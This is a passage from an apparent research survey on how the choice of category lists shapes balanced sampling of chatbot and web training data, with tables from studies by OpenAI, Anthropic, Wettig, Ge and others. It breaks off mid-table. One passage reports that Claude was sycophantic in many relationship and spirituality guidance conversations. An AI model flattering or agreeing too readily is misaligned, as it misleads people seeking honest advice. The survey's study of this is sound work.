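A residual category gives the classifier a place for prompts that don't fit a named category, but the developer then has to decide what to do with them. In ShareChat, an average of 19 percent of requests across the five chatbots fell into "Other/Unknown". A developer who sampled equally from the seven main groups, including this one, would take 14 percent of the sample from it, and a developer who dropped it would lose almost a fifth of the pool.

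*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 1,000 examples for training reasoning models to handle harmful requests safely. The team gathered 529,816 requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o then assigned each request to one or more of eight categories, such as self-harm or privacy, or to "Other". The team left out everything labeled "Other".

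They explain that this category contained harmless requests, which didn't belong in the dataset, and borderline ones that even people might struggle to judge, such as requests about politically controversial topics that countries handle differently. The team wanted to train only on requests that nearly everyone considers harmful.

That is a sensible reason for a dataset that mostly teaches refusal, since including contested political requests could have taught models one country's view of what to refuse. But without them, STAR-1 gives models no direct guidance on how to handle such requests. The team later added 915 harmless requests to discourage needless refusals. These don't fill the gap because they are rewordings of harmful requests already in the set, such as a question about breaking into a locked spreadsheet instead of a house.

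Dropping "Other" also relies on a label that classifiers often get wrong. "Other" was one of the weakest groups in Baek's test, and it had the lowest F1, 0.404, in a 12-category list of political violence that Tai and Li examined. They point out that a category defined mainly by what it excludes gives a model little guidance on when to use it. GPT-4o may have done better on STAR-1, but any request it wrongly labeled "Other" could not be selected.

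Balancing came later and affected only the examples that were left, so it could not bring back the political requests. GPT-4o scored answers written by another model and gave 2,368 examples full marks. The team then repeatedly removed an example whose category and source were both overrepresented, until 1,000 remained. The result was more even than the original pool but not uniform, because some categories had too few good examples.

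### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to improve the definitions. For each common type of error, Tai and Li read a few of the misclassified texts and decide whether the model, the definition or the human label is at fault. They rewrite only the faulty definitions, then test the revisions on new texts. This reduced the targeted errors in both category lists they tried. Improving definitions can't settle cases like the woman's request about her father, where the developer has to choose the category.

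Several labels describe such requests better than one. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to assign one or more topics to segments of religious programs. The model and the human coders shared at least one label in 83 percent of 352 segments. Macro-F1 was 0.71, so errors remained even with multiple labels. A classifier may also rarely assign more than one label. In the main training set of da Cruz Filho's team, only 13 of 25,997 harmful prompts had two labels, so the small models couldn't learn which harms occur together.

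Requests with multiple labels also need a new weighting rule. If the woman's request counts fully in both religion and counseling, it will appear in the training set 1.07 times on average, more often than a request in only one of those categories. If it counts as half a prompt in each, it will appear about 0.53 times. The second rule seems fairer, since a request shouldn't gain weight just because it touches on two subjects. That rule would also help with whole conversations that span several topics.

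The developer could instead use the model's probability for each category. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), three models sorted news sentences into fact, opinion or a mixture. They did fairly well on factual sentences but differed substantially on the other two categories, and a single label hides that uncertainty. If the model's probabilities are reliable, the developer could split a request that is 60 percent religion and 40 percent counseling between the two categories in that proportion.

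Letting a classifier abstain makes the categories cleaner, and *PERCEPT* gave this option to both the model and the human annotators. But the prompts a classifier declines to label will often be the ones that combine subjects. If a developer discards them, the model being trained sees prompts that are clearly about religion or clearly about counseling, but few that involve both. Abstentions are more useful for selecting prompts for people to read.

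People can also check the rare bins directly. They could read all 337 prompts labeled religion in a few hours and remove the 97 that don't belong. Finding the 60 missed prompts is much harder, because they are among the 9,663 prompts given other labels, and a random sample of 250 would contain only one or two. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same imbalance in labeled job postings. It makes sense to start where misses are likely, such as prompts for which religion was the classifier's second choice.

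The last remedy is to measure the error rates on a sample and correct for them. For a single category, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share as

(observed share − f) / (r − f) = (0.0337 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.03

This recovers the 3 percent of the pool that is really about religion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) extends the method to many categories, using a table of how often the classifier confuses each category with each of the others. In a simulation, 200 checked items were enough to remove most of the bias. But with 24 categories the table has 576 entries, and 200 checked prompts would leave most of them empty.

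Small errors in the false-positive rate also matter more for rare categories. If the rate were 0.5 percent, the estimate for religion would be 3.6 percent, and if it were 1.5 percent, the estimate would be 2.4 percent. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 checked prompts that are not about religion. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare rule violations on online platforms, and therefore uses most of its checks on items that don't break the rules.

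Even a perfect correction gives the number of religion prompts without identifying them. A developer who wants 200 real ones could draw 281 from the uncorrected bin, but 81 of those would be unrelated to religion. For a category this small, reading the whole bin takes less work than measuring the error rate and produces a cleaner sample.

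## How do published lists treat religion, politics and counseling?

Religion, politics and counseling are three of the five categories in the invented pool, but published lists rarely name all three. Companies and researchers built most of these lists to measure how people use chatbots, and they often don't disclose whether the lists are also used to balance training data. The balanced shares below are therefore hypothetical. They show what a developer would get by balancing data with a usage list, which is easy to borrow when its definitions are public.

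### OpenAI's 24 topics

For their 2025 paper on ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues adapted a classifier that research teams at OpenAI already used. It sorts messages into 24 topics, which the paper combines into six groups such as Writing and Practical Guidance. The guide that OpenAI publishes with its usage data adds a seventh group, Other/Unknown.

This is the list that Yan and colleagues used for ShareChat. It sorts mostly by the kind of help a user wants, and only a few topics, such as cooking and health, are subjects. Neither religion nor politics has a topic. Requests about them go to different places depending on what the user wants done, and requests for emotional help are also scattered, as these sample messages from OpenAI's instructions to the classifier show:

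| Subject | Sample message | Topic | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Whether turkey bacon is halal | Cooking and recipes | Seeking Information |
| Religion | A summary of the Book of Matthew | Argument or summary | Writing |
| Politics | Current conflicts in the Middle East | Specific information | Seeking Information |
| Politics | An essay on politics in the Middle East | Argument or summary | Writing |
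| Counseling | What to do about an angry wife | Relationships and personal reflection | Self-Expression |
| Counseling | Tips for reducing stress | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Practical Guidance |

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied the same list to Australian conversations in WildChat. A shared list makes results easier to compare, but none of these researchers can use its labels to measure how often people ask about religion.

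The topic closest to counseling is relationships and personal reflection, which made up 1.9 percent of messages according to the UNU summary. This share is a poor measure of counseling because the topic includes unrelated messages and misses relevant ones. Its samples include plans for a tenth anniversary and joy at a promotion, which few people would call counseling. A request for help with a letter to one's father counts as personal writing instead, and a user who wants an AI girlfriend counts under games and role-play.

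If a developer sampled equally from the 24 topics in a pool with ChatGPT's mix of messages, each topic would get 4.2 percent of the draws. A request about relationships would have 2.2 times its proportional weight. The weight of a request about religion would depend on the kind of help requested. Tutoring makes up 10.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, so a question about why Catholics fast during Lent would have about 0.4 times its proportional weight. Games and role-play make up only 0.4 percent, so a user's request that the model play a skeptic to help her practice defending her faith would have about ten times its proportional weight. It would be about 25 times as likely to be drawn as the question about Lent.

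Outsiders can't easily follow the 1.9 percent figure over time. OpenAI has extended its public data to September 2026, but the topic files its guide describes give only the broad groups, and one of these, Self-Expression, also includes greetings and games.

OpenAI has also used a quite different list. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sorted conversations from an experiment into 15 topics, including "Emotional Support & Empathy" and "Advice & Suggestions". A conversation about a user's angry wife could plausibly fit either. "Emotional Support & Empathy" is narrower than relationships and personal reflection, and as one of 15 topics it would get 6.7 percent of a balanced draw.

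### The same conversations under two lists

Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella examined what OpenAI's list leaves out by sorting one set of conversations in two ways. Their September 2026 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, shares its main title with OpenAI's paper but uses independent data. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Each participant exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a script on their own device removed names and contact details before the upload. The 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026.

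In the first sorting, GPT-5-mini classified each conversation into one of OpenAI's 24 topics based on its first five exchanges. Practical Guidance made up 28.8 percent of conversations, Seeking Information 22.0 percent, Writing 21.5 percent and Technical Help 8.5 percent, which is similar to OpenAI's own figures.

For the second, they computed embeddings from the first ten exchanges of each conversation, divided each country's conversations into 500 clusters, and merged these into a few dozen topics. They used one model to draft the topic names and another company's model to judge them, then reviewed the names themselves. These topics covered 91 to 95 percent of the conversations in each country.

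The second method found large differences between countries. The table gives one prominent topic for each, along with the share that topic would get if a developer balanced the country's topics:

| Country | Users | Conversations | Topics | A prominent topic | Actual share | Balanced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 88,958 | 50 | Health and wellness | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Nigeria | 243 | 44,114 | 45 | Current affairs | 7.0% | 2.2% |
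| Brazil | 246 | 40,067 | 36 | Self-reflection and emotions | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Pakistan | 206 | 29,451 | 53 | Urdu–English translation | 7.2% | 1.9% |

Religious questions were a recognizable theme in Nigeria and Pakistan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that Practical Guidance, one of OpenAI's broad groups, doesn't separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. OpenAI's 24 narrower topics do separate health, so at that level it is mainly religious questions that have no topic of their own. They are probably counted as how-to advice or tutoring.

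OpenAI's list does, though, have a topic for translation and another that includes personal reflection, so they overstate the gap when they say it has no counterpart for either. The list more clearly omits religion and earning money online, which was a top-five topic in India and Pakistan.

Clustering can also hide a subject. No religion theme appeared for Brazil, yet one of the Brazilian conversations the paper describes is about a verse of scripture. The user asked for an explanation, then described a religious role they were preparing for and a health condition that made it hard to fulfill. Conversations like this must have ended up in topics with other names, or in none, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the missing theme that Brazilians don't ask about religion.

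Balancing the clusters could also roughly halve or double the weight of similar counseling topics, depending on the list. Brazil's topic of self-reflection and emotions would fall from 5.5 to 2.8 percent of the data, because it is larger than the country's average topic. On OpenAI's list, with ChatGPT's overall shares, relationships and personal reflection would rise from 1.9 to 4.2 percent.

The ten themes used to compare countries include religion and current affairs, which probably covers much of politics, but none is about emotions or relationships. If a developer balanced data across these themes, religion would get 10 percent wherever it appeared and counseling would have no share of its own. Even a list meant to reveal local needs can easily leave out a subject, though this isn't a serious flaw when the purpose is to compare countries.

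Filtering a dataset by language may remove some people's requests for support before the data is sorted into categories. The paper also classifies conversations by whether users were asking for information, wanted a task done, or were expressing themselves. In India, 88.6 percent of the task conversations were in English, compared with 68.7 percent of the expressive ones. A developer who kept only English would lose about 11 percent of India's task conversations and 31 percent of its expressive ones. These figures are rough because the language detector often misreads Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters.

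The label for expressive conversations is also unreliable. By the end of the period, it applied to about a fifth of conversations in each country, but when one author checked a sample by hand, only 35 percent of the conversations with that label were labeled correctly. The errors are understandable, because nearly all of the expressive conversations the paper examined, 100 from each country, also contained a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a new medicine does. Another described a long-distance relationship and asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. People seldom ask for counseling on its own, so when a list allows only one label, these conversations will often end up in another category.

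These results describe people who do paid online tasks and agreed to hand over their histories, not whole countries. Two thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. The authors say they can't tell whether the differences come from the countries or from who took part. They checked two of their other classifiers against human labels, but for the 24-topic labels they only compared the totals with OpenAI's.

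### How Anthropic merged psychotherapy and counseling

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a much narrower list to study emotional conversations with Claude. The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025, removed requests to create content, such as stories and blog posts, and then looked for personal exchanges driven by emotional or psychological needs. They found 131,484 such conversations, or 2.9 percent of the total.

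Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) lists six categories: psychotherapy or counseling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. Psychotherapy and counseling were separate at first, but the researchers combined them because the two shared many themes in pilot studies on WildChat and the model's labels overlapped substantially. The merged category covers help with harmful patterns of thought or behavior and with ordinary personal problems, including those at work, at school or in a marriage.

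Merging categories that a classifier can't tell apart makes the counts more reliable, but it would change the weights in a balanced draw. Psychotherapy or counseling gets 16.7 percent as one of six categories. If it were split in two, making seven categories, the two halves together would get 28.6 percent.

Other categories on the list also overlapped. Conversations could have several labels, and in every category except sexual roleplay, more than half also counted as personal advice. If overlap alone justified a merger, Anthropic could have folded interpersonal advice into counseling too. The two roleplay categories remained separate, although together they made up less than 0.1 percent of all conversations and at most about 3 percent of the emotional ones. Because they are two of the six categories, sampling equally from each category would give roleplay a third of the draws.

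The pilot studies also showed that a conversation's subject can differ from what the user needs. In many WildChat conversations that seemed to be about coaching or therapy, users wanted things like advertisements for coaching businesses and sample assessment reports. Anthropic tried to exclude these, and the definition of counseling rules out case summaries, but the final counseling category still included people who used Claude to draft clinical documents. Some misclassification is to be expected, since the human raters and Claude agreed on the type of emotional conversation 84.3 percent of the time.

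To find out what the six categories missed, the researchers had Claude judge separately whether conversations were emotionally important to the user. The categories included 86 percent of the conversations Claude judged important. The rest often involved medical information, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic had deliberately left out because it regarded them as requests for information. Religion has no category, though some conversations classed as coaching dealt with questions about existence.

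A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a different list. It sorted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives into nine domains: relationships, career, personal development, finance, law, health and wellness, parenting, ethics, and spirituality. The list now includes a category close to religion, spirituality, but no longer has one for counseling.

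Across these lists, each of the three needs gains or loses a category depending on what the researchers wanted to measure:

| List | What it sorts | Religion | Politics | Counseling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 24 topics | ChatGPT messages | None | None | Relationships and personal reflection, 4.2% |
| The ten themes of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | ChatGPT conversations in four countries | Religion, 10% | Current affairs, 10% | None |
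| Anthropic's list of 2025 | Emotional conversations with Claude | None | None | Psychotherapy or counseling, 16.7% |
| Anthropic's list of 2026 | Requests to Claude for personal guidance | Spirituality, 11.1% | None | Spread over relationships, health and other domains |

(The percentages are shares of a balanced draw from whatever the list sorts, so the last two rows apply only within small parts of Claude's use.)

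### Why surveys find more therapy use

Surveys of chatbot users tend to put the share who seek emotional support much higher than 1.9 or 2.9 percent. Much of the gap arises because surveys count people, while these studies count messages or conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages a month, and 300 of them use five messages each to talk about their feelings. A survey covering that month would find that 30 percent of people used a chatbot for support, while a count of messages would find 1,500 out of 100,000, or 1.5 percent.

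For its study of guidance, Anthropic reduced a million conversations to about 639,000, one per user, and found that roughly 6 percent sought personal guidance. Sampling this way still produces a usage count rather than a survey of users. If every user devoted 6 percent of their conversations to such questions, this method would find 6 percent, but nearly everyone would say yes in a survey asking whether they had ever sought guidance.

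The two methods also rely on different evidence. Survey respondents may forget what they did, exaggerate it or be too embarrassed to mention it, but they know why they wrote a message, which a classifier has to infer from the text. A woman who asks for help rewording a text to her ex-husband may remember the exchange as comfort, while the classifier labels it as editing. Surveys can also cover companion apps, which are missing from ChatGPT and Claude logs.

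These figures depend as much on definitions as on method. Anthropic's 2.9 percent figure includes coaching but excludes requests for information about a medical condition, even from someone frightened by it. The 6 percent figure includes questions about careers and money. A survey that asks about "emotional support" leaves each respondent to decide what counts.

The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that OpenAI's researchers called their 1.9 percent "fairly small" and contrasted it with research that ranks therapy among the main uses of chatbots. One widely read ranking of that kind drew on online forum posts rather than a survey. People are probably more likely to post about a conversation on grief than one on a spreadsheet.

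Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* quotes The Washington Post's finding that users overwhelmingly wanted advice and companionship rather than help with productivity. The newspaper studied conversations that users had shared through public links later saved in the Internet Archive, so the sample isn't random. "Advice" could also include much of OpenAI's Practical Guidance category.

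A developer choosing weights needs both the share of messages, which measures how much of the pool a need takes up, and the share of people, which measures how many users would notice if the model handled it badly. Even a small share can be a large number of messages. At the 2.5 billion messages a day in the title of the UNU summary, 1.9 percent is about 48 million.

### Sorting by what the user wants done

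OpenAI's list mixes kinds of help with subjects, while *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) leaves subjects out and categorizes only what the user is requesting of the system. The researchers, working at Google, read 1,193 conversations drawn at random from WildChat and ShareGPT, compared their emerging categories with earlier research, and revised the list until further conversations added nothing new.

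The result has 57 types of request at the lowest level. These belong to 14 strategies, which in turn belong to six modes:

- seeking information
- processing and synthesizing information
- getting guidance on a procedure or having it carried out
- creating or transforming content
- social interaction
- talking about the conversation itself, for example to correct the model or give it a persona

The list records what a user visibly asks for, not why, because people with very different motives can make the same request. Shelby and colleagues treat topic as a separate layer that a researcher can add. Religion, politics and counseling then cut across the modes, as these invented requests show:

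| What the user wants | Religion | Politics | Counseling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | When does Ramadan begin? | Who is running for mayor? | How long do panic attacks last? |
| Content | Write a toast for a baptism | Draft a letter to my senator | Help me write to my estranged brother |
| Social interaction | I prayed today for the first time in years | I'm so angry about the election | I feel alone tonight |

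Balancing across the modes would still change each subject's share, without anyone having chosen the new share. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 prompts in the invented pool are social, and 60 of those are about religion. Another 240 religion prompts are spread over the other five modes, making up the same proportion of each. If each mode gets a sixth of 1,000 draws, religion's share rises from 3 percent to about 4.1 percent. Social messages would also make up nearly half of the religion prompts drawn, compared with a fifth of those in the pool. The sample would include more people talking about their faith and proportionally fewer asking about doctrine.

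A developer could balance subjects and modes together by drawing equally from every combination. Five subjects and six modes make 30 combinations, some of which might hold only a handful of prompts. Replacing the six modes with all 57 types of request would make 285 combinations, and religion's 300 prompts would average only about five per type. It is probably more practical to balance one layer and check that the other hasn't become badly skewed.

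Shelby and colleagues argue that lists generated by a language model from a single collection of conversations are brittle because researchers have to redo them for each new dataset. Their own list should transfer more easily, but they read 1,193 conversations, too few to find rare requests reliably. If a type of request appeared in one conversation in 1,000, there would be about a 30 percent chance that they never saw it.

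### When a usage list guides training

The four research teams describe their lists as ways to study how people use AI, and none reports balancing alignment data across the categories. OpenAI and Anthropic may balance data this way internally, with these lists or others. Anthropic's study of personal guidance is a partial exception, because the company used the results to decide what training data to create.

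Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree with users or praise them) in 9 percent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those on relationships and 38 percent of those on spirituality. Anthropic focused on relationships because that domain had the most sycophantic conversations in total, and it built synthetic relationship scenarios to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

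The figures allow a rough estimate of how rare spirituality was. Relationships made up 12 percent of guidance conversations, and sycophantic conversations about relationships made up about 3 percent. With a sycophancy rate of 38 percent, spirituality would have needed about 8 percent of guidance conversations to produce as many sycophantic ones. It produced fewer, so its share must have been smaller than that, which is under half a percent of all the conversations in the sample.

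Anthropic chose by volume, which helps the most users. Choosing by rate would have put spirituality first, and balancing would have given relationships and spirituality equal amounts of new data. Anthropic's rule is easy to defend, but its result depends on how the list divides the domains. If the researchers had split relationships into romance, family and friendship, each might have accounted for only about 1 percent of guidance conversations with sycophantic answers, and another domain could have ranked first.

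## Does changing the categories change the trained model?

The same 300 religion prompts can fill 43 percent of a balanced training set or 7 percent, depending on the list of categories. Finding out whether users would notice the difference requires training models. When two trained models get different scores, the cause may be the partition (where the boundaries between categories lie), the weights (how much each category counts), or the benchmark (the tests used to score the models). Under strict balancing, the list of categories determines the weights, so they can't be chosen separately from the partition. Most of the experiments below instead use weights chosen to do well on a benchmark, so they provide only indirect evidence about balancing.

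### Balanced and random draws of alignment data

Yasunaga and colleagues trained one model on 50,000 prompts from separate clusters and another on 50,000 random prompts from the same pool. A reward model graded the answers on five benchmarks and gave the first model an average of 7.89 and the second 7.79:

| Benchmark | Test prompts | One prompt per cluster | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 300 | 8.34 | 8.30 |
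| MT-Bench | 80 | 7.47 | 7.23 |
| Self-Reward | 250 | 8.01 | 7.97 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 7.66 | 7.53 |
| AlpacaEval | 600 | 7.97 | 7.92 |

The gap of 0.10 is more notable than it looks because the model had apparently scored 7.78 before this round of training. The random prompts therefore added almost nothing, while the clustered ones added about a tenth of a point. All ten rounds together added 0.56. However, nearly half of the gap comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, and the comparison comes without a margin of error. All five differences do point the same way, which is mildly reassuring.

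This experiment compares using clusters with using none, so it doesn't test different ways of grouping prompts against each other. The benchmarks also cover subjects like writing, coding and reasoning, so a change in how the model talks to someone who is grieving would hardly affect the scores.

Safety training offers a comparison with named categories. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it forget how to refuse dangerous requests, and developers can counter this by adding examples of safe behavior. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus some safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They had a language model label the pool by type of harm, then drew examples either at random or equally from each category. Another model scored the answers to 700 harmful prompts from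 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm):

| Safety examples added | Random draw | Equal draw per category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

With no safety examples, the score was 2.37. Balanced sampling did at least as well as random sampling at every size. The gap was largest at 150 examples, but even there the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. The number of examples mattered much more. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53, more than three times as much as balancing the 150 did. With several hundred examples, a random draw probably includes enough of every common type of harm.

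Which examples are chosen within each category could matter more than giving the categories equal shares. Pham's team also tried taking the examples closest to the center of each category instead of picking at random, with the same categories and shares. With 100 examples, the central examples scored 1.52, compared with 1.82 for the random ones (lower is better). With 1,000, the central examples did slightly worse, at 0.60 compared with 0.53. The paper gives no margin of error for the central examples.

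The harm categories and the 700 test prompts both come from an earlier project called BeaverTails. This may favor the balanced draw, because its training set evenly covers the categories used in the test. On SALAD-Bench, a benchmark from other researchers, attacks succeeded 23.4 percent of the time against the model trained on 150 balanced examples and 27.4 percent against the one trained on 150 random examples. At 350 examples, the random draw did marginally better. So the shared categories probably don't explain the whole benefit of balancing, but that benefit is small and uneven.

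### The same instructions under two lists

In R&B ("regroup and balance"), Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced one category list with another, which neither of the experiments above did. They took datasets of instructions and answers that already had categories, regrouped the examples by clustering their embeddings, and trained small models on equal draws from each group. The rule for the sampling weights stayed the same, so any difference between the models comes from the groups.

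They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better:

| Collection | Original categories | Loss | Clusters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 38 | 2.591 | 30 | 2.454 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, test version | 60 | 2.877 | 100 | 2.871 |
| Dolly | 8 | 2.788 | 7 | 2.761 |
| S1 (reasoning on mathematics) | 54 | 0.7517 | 10 | 0.7449 |

The clusters did better on all four collections, but only the first difference is large. A loss of 2.591 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13.3 equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). With the clusters, that number fell 13 percent, to 11.6. For each of the other three collections, it fell less than 3 percent.

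Dolly's original categories are mostly tasks, such as brainstorming, summarization and creative writing, while its seven clusters are mostly subjects, including music, sports and entertainment. Brainstorming makes up an eighth of the training data when each original category is sampled equally, and questions about music make up a seventh when each cluster is. Switching from the original categories to the clusters changed the training data considerably but hardly changed the loss.

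There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. Ge's team tried many numbers of clusters but only one version of the original list, so the clusters had more chances to produce a good result. The advantage might also fade with longer training. In a separate run on Dolly with 20 times as many steps, equal draws from the original eight categories reached a loss of 2.733, lower than either figure in the table, but the team didn't train on the clusters for that long. The paper is also unclear about whether it averages the loss over examples or over groups. If it averages over groups, the new groups changed how the loss was measured as well as the training data.

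The models had 125 million parameters (500 million for the mathematics), which is tiny by current standards. Loss measures how well a model predicts text like that in the collection, so it doesn't show whether people who asked about religion got better answers.

### Sorting the web by topic and format

Researchers have compared more category lists, with larger models, in pretraining. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages by both topic and format. A bread recipe, for example, shares a topic (food and dining) with a restaurant review and a format (tutorial) with a guide to fixing a tap.

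The researchers wanted a short list of recognizable categories, none of them tiny. They drafted broad definitions based on existing classifications, including a volunteer-run web directory, the categories of Google's advertising service and Wikipedia's ontology. After a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, sorted sample pages, they reviewed its labels and revised the definitions.

The team merged many categories. Mining, agriculture, manufacturing and utilities became "Industrial", mathematics joined science and technology, and recipes joined tutorials. The team also merged formats that the model couldn't reliably distinguish, such as comment sections and discussion forums. They ended with 24 topics and 24 formats. Religion and politics each have a topic. Counseling doesn't, so mental health falls under health, and family and relationships fall under social life.

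To label all 200 billion tokens with less compute, the team trained a classifier with 140 million parameters, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. The classifier was trained on the probabilities that the large model gave to all 24 options, so it could learn how uncertain each label was as well as which option was most likely. The team also shuffled the options for every page, in case the model was more likely to choose those near the top.

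For comparison, the team sorted the same pages into 24 clusters with k-means and measured how much the clusters had in common with the two lists. Normalized mutual information is defined as

NMI(A, B) = 2 · I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B))

Here I(A; B) is the information that one set of labels gives about the other, and H is the uncertainty in each set by itself. The result is 0 if the labels are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It was 0.46 between clusters and topics, but only 0.13 between clusters and formats. Using 576 clusters instead of 24 barely changed either figure.

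The clusters therefore corresponded to subjects and mostly not to formats. If the same is true of prompts as of web pages, a developer who balances across clusters is roughly balancing subjects, and the mix of requests for a draft, an explanation or a conversation stays about as uneven as before.

To choose weights, Wettig's team used a method called RegMix. They trained 512 very small models on different random mixtures, then fitted a regression that predicts a mixture's loss on two tests. One was MMLU, which asks exam questions on many subjects, and the other was HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. They picked the mixture with the best prediction, allowing no category more than 6.5 times its natural share, and trained a model with a billion parameters on it. These are percentages of correct answers:

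| Weights | Average of nine tests | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 51.6 | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| Optimized over clusters | 53.2 | 59.4 | 66.1 |
| Optimized over topics | 53.7 | 56.2 | 70.3 |
| Optimized over formats | 53.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Optimized over topics and formats | 54.6 | 60.1 | 69.7 |

Optimizing the weights raised the average score by 1.6 to 2.1 points with any single list of categories. The choice of list changed the average by at most half a point, which could be noise, but it mattered much more on individual tests. The topic model scored 4.5 points higher than the format model on school science and 4.7 points lower on HellaSwag. It also scored lower on HellaSwag than the model with natural proportions, although HellaSwag was one of the two tests used to choose its weights.

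For the last row, the team multiplied each page's topic weight by its format weight. This is reasonable when topic and format are nearly independent, and their normalized mutual information was only about 0.10. The combination gained 3.0 points, which is less than the sum of the separate gains (3.9) but more than either list achieved alone.

None of these models trained on equal shares of the 24 topics. The results show that the categories are useful for adjusting a mixture, but not that balancing them would beat the natural proportions.

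Wettig's team also showed that much of a quality filter's gain can come from changing the mix of topics and formats. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favors educational pages, raised the average from 51.6 to 54.2. Matching only the filter's shares of topics and formats, and drawing pages at random within them, raised it to 53.8, or 84 percent of the gain. For a different filter, DCLM-fasttext, matching the shares reproduced only 35 percent of the gain. If prompts work similarly, filtering a balanced pool for quality may change its category weights considerably. This may have happened when NVIDIA's team sampled HelpSteer2 by complexity.

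### Several lists under the same weighting method

Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, sorted one collection of text by its seven sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and also by topic. To find topics, they grouped the documents into 10,000 clusters, had GPT-4o summarize each, and grouped these into 300 larger clusters, which GPT-4o named. The 300 names overlapped and mixed broad subjects with narrow ones (gaming appeared beside entertainment), so GPT-4o merged them into 12. The final list includes relationships, health and politics but not religion.

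They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and averaged their scores on nine tests. A random draw of the data gave a score of 43.49. With RegMix, weighting by source gave 43.89 and weighting by topic gave 44.39. With a temperature rule, weighting by source gave 43.81 and weighting by topic gave 44.67, a difference of 0.86 points. The temperature-rule comparison is more relevant to balancing, because that rule sets the weights from the sizes of the categories, without any influence from benchmarks.

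The topic labels were also fairly rough. When Peng's team asked GPT-4o to pick the most relevant topic for a document, it chose the assigned one only 57 percent of the time. Categories don't seem to need to be very accurate to be useful for pretraining, though this is less reassuring for a small category, where each prompt carries a lot of weight.

Min, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, combined six partitions with three ways of setting weights. DoReMi gives more weight to categories where a small model lags furthest behind a reference model. Perf gives more to categories that improved scores in preliminary runs. RegMix works as it did for WebOrganizer. Each figure is an average over nine tests for a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

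| Partition | DoReMi | Perf | RegMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clusters | 39.94 | 41.04 | 40.72 |
| Spherical k-means clusters | 42.77 | 42.78 | 40.63 |
| Peng's topics | 40.25 | 40.11 | 39.64 |
| WebOrganizer topics | 42.76 | 44.23 | 40.08 |
| WebOrganizer formats | 42.79 | 44.25 | 40.77 |
| GEM clusters | 43.95 | 44.79 | 41.45 |

The choice of partition affects the trained model's score here, with the best partition scoring 4.7 points above the worst under Perf weighting and 1.8 points above it under RegMix. The weighting method matters about as much, since the score for WebOrganizer's topics varies by 4.2 points depending on which method is used. Which partition scores higher can also depend on the weighting method. Plain k-means scores 3.2 points below WebOrganizer's topics under Perf but 0.6 points above them under RegMix.

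Min's team designed the winning partition and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. The table also includes no model trained on the data's natural proportions, so it can't show which combinations improve on them.

GEM groups embeddings by direction and penalizes clusters of unequal size. This penalty may help when an optimizer sets the weights afterward, but it would defeat the purpose of category balancing. If each of K clusters held 1/K of the pool, balanced and proportional sampling would be the same, and rare subjects would get no extra weight.

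### Does a finer list help?

When researchers optimize the weights, they can split a category and still recover the old mixture by adjusting the new categories' weights together, so in principle a finer list can't make the best mixture worse. But under balanced sampling, a finer list can make the mixture worse, because splitting a category raises its total weight whether or not that helps the model.

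Even with optimized weights, a finer list can do harm in practice. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, compared WebOrganizer's 24 topics with 288 pairs of a topic and a format, such as academic writing about health. They tested three optimizers on models with a billion parameters, again by percentage of correct answers:

| Weights | ARC, 24 categories | ARC, 288 categories | HellaSwag, 24 categories | HellaSwag, 288 categories |
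|---|---|---|---|---|
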